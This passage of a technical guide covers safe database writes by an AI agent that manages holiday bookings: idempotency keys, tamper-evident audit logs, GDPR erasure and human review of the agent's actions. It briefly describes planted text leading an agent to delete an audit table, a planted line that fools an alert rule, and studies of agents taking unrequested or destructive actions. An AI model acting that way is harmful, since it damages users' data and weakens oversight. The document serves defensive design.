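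Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* warns that an outbox's relay may send a message more than once. If the relay crashes after the mail service accepts an email but before it marks the row as sent, the row will still be pending when the relay restarts, and it will send the email again.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so the receiving service can recognise a repeat. If the service gets the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. Ana's relay can use the outbox row's `effect_id` as the key. The row exists before the first attempt, so every retry carries the same key.

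Checking before each retry doesn't always prevent a duplicate. Suppose the refund request times out and the relay finds no refund at the payment provider. The request may have been lost or may still be on its way, and until it arrives, the check gives the same result in both cases. Li proves that a sender that always completes the task when the request was lost must eventually send it again. If the original was only delayed for longer than the sender waited, the service acts twice. Waiting prevents this only if the longest possible delay is known, and few services publish one.

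Li's experiments support this. Over 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, the strongest models almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost (0.5% of cases), because they checked first, but they repeated it in 56% of cases when the original request was still in transit. Giving every write an optional key cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, the figures were 94% and 1.5 minutes.

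The harness should create the key, because a model may not reuse a key it made itself. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code failed after some of its writes had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of these failures led to a harmful recovery, such as a duplicate order or a deletion. In a pilot of 17 cases, asking the model to name each operation didn't detectably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new name when it rewrote its code. Li's agents did better, attaching keys in 98% of runs, but most ran on stronger models, and they repeated single calls instead of rewriting programs. The two retries that used a new key both produced duplicates, while none of the 432 that reused the key did.

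Some systems compute the key from the content of the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) combines chosen input fields and treats a match within 24 hours (by default) as a repeat. If those fields were the guest and the amount, a guest owed two separate refunds of €180 on the same day would get only one. Trofimov and Novikov found this problem in recorded runs. Keys based on content would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 runs they would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again.

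A key from the outbox avoids this, but it can't detect two requests for the same action. If the model requests the refund for booking 7 in call-4 and again in call-5, the outbox gets two rows with different keys, and the provider pays both. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) defines each effect by its run and key, so a second run could repeat the refund even if the key were `refund:7`. Ana's database needs its own rule, such as rejecting any refund that takes the total above what the guest paid.

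Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether an action happened. Xu crashed a runtime after an action had taken effect but before the runtime had recorded it. When the runtime used keys but didn't check the receiving service afterwards, it produced no duplicates but couldn't determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 crashes. When it did check, it could determine this in all 100. Xu built both the runtime and the receiving service and reused 24 constructed cases, so the perfect scores apply only to that set-up, not to agents in general.

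If it's unclear whether a refund went through, Ana's relay can send it again with the same key and save the result. Many mail services don't accept keys, so for those the relay should check the list of sent mail. If the list doesn't show whether the message was sent, the relay should mark the row as unknown and flag it for a person to check.

### Stopping the process between any two statements

When triggers write the log, cancelling Ana's twelve bookings takes 28 SQL statements. The harness opens the transaction, fills `change_context`, updates twelve bookings, inserts twelve emails into the outbox, empties `change_context` and commits. The test runs on a copy of her database with the relay turned off. It kills the process in each of the 27 gaps between statements and once more after the commit, and it restores the copy each time.

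After each kill, a separate program opens the database and counts cancelled bookings, log entries and outbox rows for call-3. All three counts should be zero in each of the first 27 runs and twelve in the last. If the program finds twelve cancellations but no log entries, the log write happens after the cancellations commit. If it finds twelve log entries but no cancellations, the log write happens in an earlier transaction.

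Values can be wrong even when the counts match. The program should therefore apply the new values from each log entry, in order, to the original copy, then compare every table that has triggers with the same table in the test database. A row that differs suggests an unlogged change or a false entry. Dos Santos Filho's event-sourced system uses a similar replay and compares hashes (short fingerprints of the data) to confirm that the log produces the current state.

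The comparison program needs testing too. Trofimov and Novikov found that theirs skipped large tables, so it reported no changes to shopping carts. To catch such a fault, the operator can deliberately move the log write after the commit and confirm that the test fails. Changing one booking with the triggers disabled should also make the replay fail.

Killing a process doesn't simulate a power failure, because the operating system can still save data the process had handed over. In SQLite's write-ahead mode, a power failure can erase the latest commits if `synchronous` is set to `NORMAL`. The bookings and the log would still match, but the relay might already have sent emails for cancellations that no longer exist. Ana's service should use `FULL`, and the operator can test this setting by cutting the power to a virtual machine.

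The operator tests the relay against a fake payment provider that accepts keys. The operator kills the relay after the provider accepts the €180 refund but before the relay marks it as sent. After the relay restarts, the provider should receive a second request with the same key and record only one refund. The operator then repeats the test with the provider ignoring keys, which should produce two refunds. If it produces only one, the relay probably never sent the second request, in which case the first test didn't show that the key prevents a duplicate refund.

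## Protecting the audit log and deleting personal data from it

Writing each entry in the same transaction as its change makes the audit log match the bookings at the moment of the commit, but it doesn't stop anyone from editing the log afterwards. A support engineer who cancelled a booking by mistake could add `run-88` to the entry to blame the agent. An operator facing a claim from Ana could delete the agent's entries. The log also holds guests' names and phone numbers, which the law may require Ana to delete. Her service needs a log that resists changes but still allows personal data to be deleted.

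The table lists six protections, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What someone needs to change an old entry unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Append-only by coding convention | Write access to the database |
| Insert-only permissions | An administrator's account, or write access to the file |
| A copy in a separate store | Write access to both stores |
| A hash chain | The ability to recompute every later fingerprint, and control of any outside copy of the last one |
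| A Merkle tree with a published root | To make the change before the operator publishes the root |
| Write-once storage | To make the change before the entry reaches the storage, or control of the storage itself |

The order is only rough. A hash chain in a single database is weaker than a plain copy elsewhere, because anyone who can edit one entry can recompute the fingerprints after it.

### Conventions, permissions and copies

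*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a common format for storing agents' memories, with working software. Its audit log is of the weakest kind. The log is a SQLite table. The project's code only inserts rows into it, but the database doesn't block updates or deletions. In a threat analysis, Munirathinam notes that anyone with write access to the file can delete a row to hide an approval, or add one to frame somebody else, and lists such insiders among the risks that the format can't reduce. The planned fixes are a hash chain, regular exports to write-once storage and a read-only database account for the review screen.

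Insert-only permissions stop the harness, and any model that misuses it, from altering old entries. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks tool calls before they run. In the paper's opening example, planted text leads an agent to send one command that reads a table of users and then deletes a table called `audit_log`. In PostgreSQL, the operator can give the harness an account that may read and insert log entries but not update, delete or truncate them. That account must not own the table, because an owner can drop it.

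SQLite has no accounts, so Ana's database needs triggers that reject the change:

```sql
CREATE TRIGGER audit_log_no_update BEFORE UPDATE ON audit_log
BEGIN
  SELECT RAISE(ABORT, 'audit_log is append-only');
END;
```

A second trigger does the same for deletions. Like the logging triggers, it needs the `recursive_triggers` setting to catch a `REPLACE` command. A command could also drop both triggers. To prevent that, the harness can register an authorizer, a function that SQLite calls while it prepares each command. The authorizer can reject every `DROP` command and allow insertions into the log only from the logging triggers, so that free SQL can't forge an entry. None of this stops someone who opens Ana's file with another program from changing the log.

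A copy on another machine does help against that person. The copying program should fetch new entries itself, so that the harness never holds a credential for the second store. Comparing the two logs reveals edits, deletions and a swapped database file. This does not protect entries written since the last copy.

### A hash chain through three of Ana's entries

In a hash chain, a hash function computes each fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

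h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ e(i) )

Here e(i) is the content of entry i, h(i−1) is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ means joining the two. SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. A small change in its input gives a completely different output.

The example below uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds a number that stands for the entry's contents, and keeps the last three digits. Entry 312 is the last of the twelve cancellations, 313 is Ana's phone correction and 314 is booking 41. The fingerprint of entry 311 is 150. Someone then deletes the run number from entry 312 to make the cancellation look like Ana's own, which changes the number that stands for the entry's contents from 412 to 419.

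| Entry | Number for its contents | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 412, then 419 | 462 | 469 |
| 313 | 905 | 139 | 188 |
| 314 | 238 | 211 | 554 |

Originally, 150 × 7 + 412 = 1,462, which gives 462. After the edit, the result is 469, so a program that checks the chain reports a mismatch at entry 312. The forger can replace the stored 462 with 469, but then entry 313 fails, because 469 × 7 + 905 = 4,188, which gives 188 instead of 139. To hide the edit, the forger must replace all three fingerprints. The forgery then passes every check inside the database and can be detected only if someone has kept the number 211 elsewhere.

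The toy function is easy to cheat because entries numbered 412 and 1,412 would have the same fingerprint. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A chain can also raise false alarms. The program must turn an entry into the same bytes at every check, but the log stores old and new values in JSON, a text format that allows several ways to write the same data. If a software update changed the order of the fields, every entry would look forged. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a recorder for agents' actions that avoids this problem by using a binary format with only one valid encoding for each record.

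Designers also have to choose which fields the fingerprint covers. In the code Yuan and colleagues give for AEGIS, it covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous fingerprint. The decision to allow or block the call isn't listed, so unless the tool-call field contains it, someone could change "block" to "allow" and the chain would still pass verification. The fingerprint in Ana's log should cover every column, including `approval_id`.

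SQLite has no built-in SHA-256 function, so the harness has to register one for the logging triggers to call. A support tool that connects without that function can't change a booking, which is safer than changing it without extending the chain. Because each transaction in Ana's database locks out other writers, two log entries can't both link to the same previous entry.

### Merkle trees, published roots and write-once storage

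With a chain alone, the operator can prove to an outsider that one entry is genuine only by handing over every entry between that one and the last fingerprint the outsider trusts, including entries about other guests.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The program computes a fingerprint of each entry, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left, called the root. Entries 311 to 314 need two rounds of pairing. To prove that entry 313 belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the entry, the fingerprint of 314, and the joint fingerprint of 311 and 312. The outsider computes the fingerprint of 313, then the joint fingerprint of 313 and 314, then the root, and checks that it matches the published root.

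A proof for a log of four entries needs two extra fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Starting from one entry, 20 doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 extra fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

Ana's operator can use the same method across all 10,000 landlords. Each database keeps its own chain, and the latest fingerprint from each chain becomes one leaf of a tree. The tree's single root covers all the chains. Ana's proof needs 14 fingerprints, none of which reveals another landlord's bookings.

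Someone outside the operator's control has to receive the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They post only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous one. They measured the processing that 100 postings used and projected the cost at assumed prices. Posting roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower rate, posting one root a minute to cover all of Ana's fellow landlords would cost about $3.30 a day.

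*Right to History* (2026) argues that blockchains are too heavy for the log of one person's agent, because several machines must agree on each record and the real need is to protect that person's history from the agent. This is a convincing objection to running a blockchain to store the log, but a weaker one to posting a root on an existing blockchain, since the operator then needs no machines of its own. Ana doesn't need a blockchain for a dispute with her operator, though. If the service emails her the latest fingerprint every evening, the operator can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting those emails.

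Write-once storage blocks changes instead of revealing them. Amazon's Object Lock, for example, has a mode in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for a company's internal audits. They recommend a public ledger only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. Ana's service should therefore use insert-only permissions, a hash chain, an hourly copy to write-once storage and the evening email.

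### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS

For each action, the Flight Recorder stores the call the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the work. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

The recorder chains the events, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them and links each tree's root to the previous tree's root. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated events. They tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two events, and repeated the test as they added each layer of protection.

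| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With roots on a public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing two people different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain scored 90% because it missed a change at one of the ten test positions, the last event, whose fingerprint no later event contained. With a hundred test positions, the same weakness would have produced 99%, so the position of the miss matters more than the percentage. The Merkle tree detected this change because the 10,000 events made exactly 100 full batches. In a live log, the newest events may still be waiting for a batch to fill. Ana's database gained only 14 entries on the day of the mistake, so filling a batch of 100 could take a week. Her service should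 close each batch after a set time instead of waiting for it to fill.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the system then had to sign a ledger entry, which a live system could do in the background. Shah and Kathrotia measured similar overhead for their chained records, with medians between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds and an average size of 524 bytes, which is too little time and storage for Ana to notice.

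AEGIS records the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the policy decision. It has separate records for calls it allowed, blocked or held for human review. It also signs each fingerprint with the agent's private key, so somebody who can edit the log but doesn't have that key can't recompute a valid chain.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) rates the design of this signed chain at its highest level of evidence integrity. When Yuan and colleagues tested how well AEGIS stops attacks, it blocked all 48 in their collection, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They report no test in which anyone altered the log. The Flight Recorder therefore has better evidence for tamper detection, although its tests used simulated events and attacks that its developers chose.

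### What a valid chain can't show

Deleting entries 313 and 314 leaves a shorter chain in which every fingerprint is correct. Ana's phone correction and booking 41 disappear from the history, so a repair based on that log could overwrite both. A checking program can detect the deletion only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest sequence number and fingerprint kept outside the database.

The operator can also rewrite the whole log from the first entry and sign it correctly, because it controls the database, the code and the signing keys. Someone can detect this only by comparing the log with a fingerprint that left the operator's control before the rewrite. An operator can also delay sending fingerprints while it edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that somebody has to watch for late ones, so Ana should ask why if her evening email doesn't arrive.

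Fingerprints also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The Flight Recorder's developers exclude completeness from their goals because an action that avoids the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. AEGIS likewise misses calls that bypass its software. A possible remedy is to run the tool-call handler on hardware that can prove which code it is running, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work.

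A mathematical proof can help with missing log entries. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents an architecture in which agents can't change shared data themselves. They propose changes to a central program, which checks each proposal against a list of rules. The rules come from an ontology, which here means an expert's formal description of a field of work. Only the central program can change the data or write to the log.

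The audit-log theorem, in its informal version, makes four claims:

- Every change to the data appears in the log as approved.
- Every proposal that the program rejects or passes to a person appears with the reason.
- Each decision adds exactly one entry, and nothing else adds any.
- Entries never change afterwards.

The theorem allows for malicious proposals from agents and mistakes in the rules. It assumes that the software around the central program, including the harness and the sandbox, works. When a person decides the difficult cases, all other activity has to stop until that person answers. Sterling says a language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix, and that he found errors in earlier versions of some of the proofs.

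A correct proof covers the program but not the file that holds its log. A support engineer could still edit Ana's file directly, so Ana's service would still need the chain. The proof also wouldn't have prevented the agent's mistake, because without a rule about duplicates, the central program would have approved all twelve cancellations and logged them accurately.

A chain also can't detect entries that were false when the harness wrote them. If an attacker takes over the harness at 10:30, only the entries that the service anchored before then remain good evidence, which is a reason to anchor often.

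### Duties to keep logs and duties to delete data

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets logging duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period for either. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection.

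None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

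Managing holiday bookings isn't on the Annex III list, so Ana's service probably has no logging duty under the Act. That would change if she asked the agent to screen job applications from cleaners.

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Article 12 normally gives the organisation one month to respond, plus up to two more if requests are complex or numerous.

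Suppose the guest of booking 7 asks Ana to erase everything about him while they are still arguing over the €180. Ana can keep the entries she needs for that dispute. Once the dispute is over and any tax deadlines have passed, she would struggle to justify keeping his phone number in a log. The request goes to Ana because she decides why the service stores guests' data, and the operator has to help her carry it out.

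Deleting the booking leaves its data in the audit log, which holds the old and new values of every change. The trigger for deletions also copies the whole row into the log again. Munirathinam's software has a similar problem. By default it only marks a memory as deleted, to preserve the audit trail, and it offers permanent deletion for GDPR requests. But its audit log records each call exactly, so the log may still contain the memory's text even after permanent deletion.

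Removing the guest's entries would break the chain, and write-once storage wouldn't allow it. Keeping personal data out of the chained entries avoids both problems.

### Encrypting log entries and destroying the key

If Ana closed her account and wanted all her data deleted, her service would need only one key per landlord. To delete a single guest's data, the service needs a key for each guest.

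1. When a guest first books, the service creates a random key and saves it in a key store outside Ana's database.
2. The logging trigger encrypts the guest's name, phone number and special requests with that key and puts the result in a separate table. The log entry keeps the booking number, the status and a fingerprint of the encrypted text.
3. When Ana approves an erasure request, the service first removes the guest's details from the bookings table. The trigger encrypts and logs this change like any other, so the key must still exist at this point.
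4. The service deletes the guest's rows from the table of encrypted values and then destroys the key.
5. It adds a log entry for the erasure that contains the guest's number but not his name.

The chain still verifies, because the log entries and their fingerprints haven't changed. The write-once copy still contains the encrypted text, but nobody can read it without the key. If the operator keeps backups of the key store for 30 days, the erasure isn't complete until the last of those backups expires.

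The Flight Recorder instead derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. But destroying an event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. However, a batch can contain events about many guests, and by their formula the master secret can recreate the batch key. Random keys for each guest avoid both problems.

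Their recorder also takes its fingerprint from the unencrypted contents, so even after the key is gone, someone who knows the rest of an entry could try every possible phone number until the fingerprint matched. Taking the fingerprint from the encrypted text prevents this. For identifiers that must stay in the log, such as the guest's number, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can recompute without a secret key.

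Regulators haven't clearly accepted key destruction as erasure. In guidance from 2018, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said that making encrypted data on a blockchain practically inaccessible comes closer to the effects of erasure but isn't erasure in the strict sense. It left open whether the two are equivalent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treated encrypted personal data as personal data in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the GDPR. They say this depends on the country, how long the operator keeps records, and whether the remaining details can identify someone.

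Those details can identify a person. After the erasure, the log still shows that one guest had booking 7 and received a refund, so anyone with the payment provider's records could work out who it was. Ana's operator should therefore delete the encrypted values wherever possible, rely on destroying the key only for write-once copies and old backups, and give the write-once storage an expiry date.

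The session log is harder to clean. When the agent listed Ana's bookings, a single tool result held the details of many guests, so it can't be encrypted under any one guest's key. The service can instead encrypt each run under a separate key and destroy that key after a fixed time, such as 90 days. If a guest asks for erasure sooner, the operator has to delete the contents of every run that mentions that guest, including details about other guests. A short limit conflicts with the advice of Shah and Kathrotia to keep messages for as long as the agent's long-term memory contains anything taken from them. Ana's agent gets its facts from her database and needs long-term memory less, so a short limit suits it.

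### Testing edits, missing entries and erasure

All three tests run on a copy of Ana's database. In the first, the operator tries to change entry 303 through the harness's connection, using an update, a deletion and a `REPLACE`. The database should reject each attempt. The operator then opens the file with another program, drops the protective triggers and removes the run number from the entry. The checking program should report entry 303 as changed. The operator repeats this for each column, restoring the copy each time. If the checking program doesn't report a change to `approval_id`, the fingerprint doesn't cover that column.

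Next, the operator edits entry 303 again and recomputes all the fingerprints from there to the end. The check inside the database should now pass, and the comparison with the emailed fingerprint should fail. If both pass, the checking program may be reading the "outside" fingerprint from the same database.

To test whether a missing tail is detected, the operator deletes the last two entries, 313 and 314. The chain should still verify, which confirms that the test reproduces the weakness, but comparing the log with the email should show that the log ends too early. The operator then adds two new entries and deletes them before the next email is sent. No check based on the email can detect this deletion, but the hourly copy should reveal it if the copy ran while the entries were in the log. Repeating the deletion at different times shows how long a new entry stays unprotected.

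The erasure test needs a made-up guest whose name and phone number are long random strings. The guest makes a booking, the agent reads and cancels it, and Ana corrects the phone number through her screen. Before the erasure, the operator should be able to find both strings in the bookings table and decrypt them in the log, because otherwise a later search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the data was erased.

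After the erasure, the operator searches for the strings in:

- the database file itself, including the space that SQLite has freed but not overwritten
- SQLite's write-ahead file
- the session log, the outbox and the sandbox's saved files
- the copies and backups, after decrypting whatever the remaining keys can open

SQLite can leave deleted text in the file unless the operator turns on `secure_delete` or rebuilds the file with `VACUUM`. The search should find neither string, the chain should still verify, and a second guest's log entries should still decrypt. If those entries no longer decrypt, the two guests probably shared a key.

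Finally, if the operator restores a backup of the database from before the erasure, the guest's details will reappear in the bookings table. The service should then reapply every erasure made since that backup before Ana or the agent can open the database. It needs a list of those erasures stored outside the backup, because the restored log ends before they happened.

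## Reviewing what the agent did

A protected log helps Ana only if someone can find the right entries in it. Suppose the guest of booking 15 complains at 11:00 that his stay has disappeared. The reviewer, a support engineer at the company that runs the service, needs to find out what changed, on whose authority, what input led to it, and what else depended on it. Working in that order saves time because each answer narrows the next search.

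### Tracing the 11:00 complaint

The reviewer starts with the booking that the guest complained about:

```sql
SELECT seq, changed_at, run_id, tool_call_id, approval_id
FROM audit_log
WHERE table_name = 'bookings' AND row_key = 15
ORDER BY seq;
```

This search returns two entries. Entry 306 is a cancellation at 10:02:41 by call-3 of run-88, and entry 313 is Ana's phone correction at 10:20. A search for everything that call-3 changed returns entries 301 to 312, the twelve cancellations.

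Ana did ask the agent to cancel duplicates, so some of the twelve are probably right. The duplicate check suggested earlier for refunds also works here. The reviewer can search for cancellations that left no other confirmed booking with the same guest, flat and dates:

```sql
SELECT c.id
FROM audit_log AS l
JOIN bookings AS c ON c.id = l.row_key
WHERE l.run_id = 'run-88' AND l.tool_call_id = 'call-3'
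  AND l.table_name = 'bookings'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM bookings AS k
    WHERE k.id <> c.id AND k.status = 'confirmed'
      AND k.guest_id = c.guest_id AND k.flat_id = c.flat_id
      AND k.arrival = c.arrival AND k.departure = c.departure);
```

The query returns bookings 7, 15 and 22. It uses the bookings as they stand at 11:00, so if Ana had since moved one of the remaining bookings to other dates, its cancelled duplicate would also appear in the list. On a busier day, the reviewer should run the query on a copy of the database as it was just after entry 312. If the agent had cancelled both copies of a booking, the query would list both, although only one would need restoring.

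All twelve entries list rule-12 as their authority. This rule lets the agent cancel bookings, so no person approved these cancellations. If Ana had confirmed a list, the reviewer would compare the booking numbers stored with her answer to the rows that changed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a two-way version of this comparison, in which every change during a run must match a record of an approved and executed action, and every such record must match a change. The check catches actions that skipped approval, actions that silently failed, and actions approved for one target that took effect on another.

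In Ana's service, triggers create the log entries from the changes, so the entries would match the changes even if nobody had approved anything. The check has to use the stored approvals instead. It still wouldn't catch the agent's mistake, because rule-12 allowed all twelve cancellations and all twelve happened.

To find the input, the reviewer looks up call-3 in the session log and reads backwards. In call-2, the model's script compared guests and flats but ignored dates, so bookings for two separate weeks looked like duplicates. The reviewer should also read the rows that call-1 returned, because an instruction planted in a special-requests box could have led to the same cancellations, and the operator would then need a different fix.

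The last step is to find what depended on the cancellations. The outbox lists twelve emails and the €180 refund under run-88. Entry 313 shows that booking 15 now has a newer phone number. Another query finds bookings that have taken the freed dates:

```sql
SELECT n.id AS new_booking, c.id AS cancelled_booking
FROM bookings AS c
JOIN bookings AS n ON n.flat_id = c.flat_id AND n.id <> c.id
WHERE c.id IN (7, 15, 22) AND n.status = 'confirmed'
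  AND n.arrival < c.departure AND n.departure > c.arrival;
```

It returns booking 41, which overlaps with booking 22. Simply restoring booking 22 would put two guests in the same flat.

These queries miss runs that only read the wrong data. If another run had used the shortened list to plan the cleaning, the reviewer would have to find that in that run's session log. Context records file-access events in its audit log, which makes such reads easier to trace.

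### How carefully people check approvals

By 11:00 the guests have already received their emails. A service can involve a reviewer earlier, but each option has a cost.

| Type of review | What Ana sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A prompt for every cancellation, email and refund | She may stop reading them |
| Review of a proposed set | One list of changes before any take effect | The bookings may change while she reads |
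| Review afterwards | Nothing, unless a check finds a problem | Guests have already received the emails |

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's results, 1,053 testers each saw such a command and only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model reviewing the same commands blocked 937 (89%).

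Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who tired of approval prompts could either set up a sandbox, which took effort to maintain, or turn the prompts off. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions instead. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK still start with manual approval, so an operator who uses it to build a service like Ana's has to choose which mode to use.

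Resilient Cyber reports that on Anthropic's own benchmarks, the model reviewer wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic cautions against replacing careful human review with it on high-stakes infrastructure. Ana's case would also be harder than many coding cases, because cancelling booking 15 looks just like cancelling a duplicate, while a command that erases a disk looks dangerous on its own. A model reviewer could tell the two cancellations apart only if the harness also gave it Ana's other bookings.

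Ana isn't a programmer, so a study of people outside the software industry is more relevant to her. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those that a model referred to them, and a third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four types of action.

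| | Approve every action | Model review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of prompts for unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to people in the second group, who still approved almost half. Even in the group that had to approve every action, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. The rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

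Participants had nothing real at stake, which may have made them less careful. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the differences between groups are less certain than the high approval rates within each group.

Prompts can also leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

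### Reviewing a list before it takes effect

People seem to read plans more carefully than single prompts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which would be hard to explain if they approved plans without reading them. This rate doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, since a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

Ana's service should therefore show her all twelve cancellations in one list, each next to the matching booking that would remain, if there is one. Nine would have a match. Bookings 7, 15 and 22 would have a warning that no other booking has those dates, and the harness should put these three warnings at the top. The condition that found the mistakes at 11:00 can produce the warnings before the cancellations happen. If Ana edits a booking while the list is open, the version check described earlier rejects the outdated set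 of cancellations.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and not treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If Ana approves ten lists in a row, the harness shouldn't start approving lists for her. She should also be able to reject one cancellation without rejecting the rest, or reject the whole method if it ignores dates.

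Showing a list for every small change would bring the fatigue back. The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets agents read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. By default, the agent must ask before it submits a workflow or writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. Ana's agent could read bookings and add notes without asking, but show her a list for cancellations and refunds.

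### Sampling and alerts

Random sampling is useful for finding faults that recur. If one run in 200 contains a wrong change, a sample of 100 runs has a 39% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and a sample of about 600 raises that to 95%. But an operator who reviews a random 5% of runs has only a 5% chance of picking run-88, so Ana's service also needs alerts that check every run.

An alert can only be based on what the records contain. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues wrote five general rules that require prior approval for risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out. They applied the rules to recorded runs without running any agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If 10,000 landlords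 each started one harmless run a day, that rate would produce about 2,930 false alarms daily.

The false alarms came mostly from gaps in the records. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve later actions. Without recorded approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. The records also have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't use them to test rules such as "the user must have consented within the last 24 hours".

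Other agent records contain approvals. In τ-bench, the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes data, and 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs include explicit permission before the change.

Compared with flagging all payments, a rule that flagged only payments to people who weren't in the account's earlier records cut false alarms in banking from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But one planted line that made the attacker look like a known payee defeated this rule in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues stopped the trick by trusting only results that answered a lookup the agent had made. An alert in Ana's service should likewise get guests and payments from the database, not from text in the session log.

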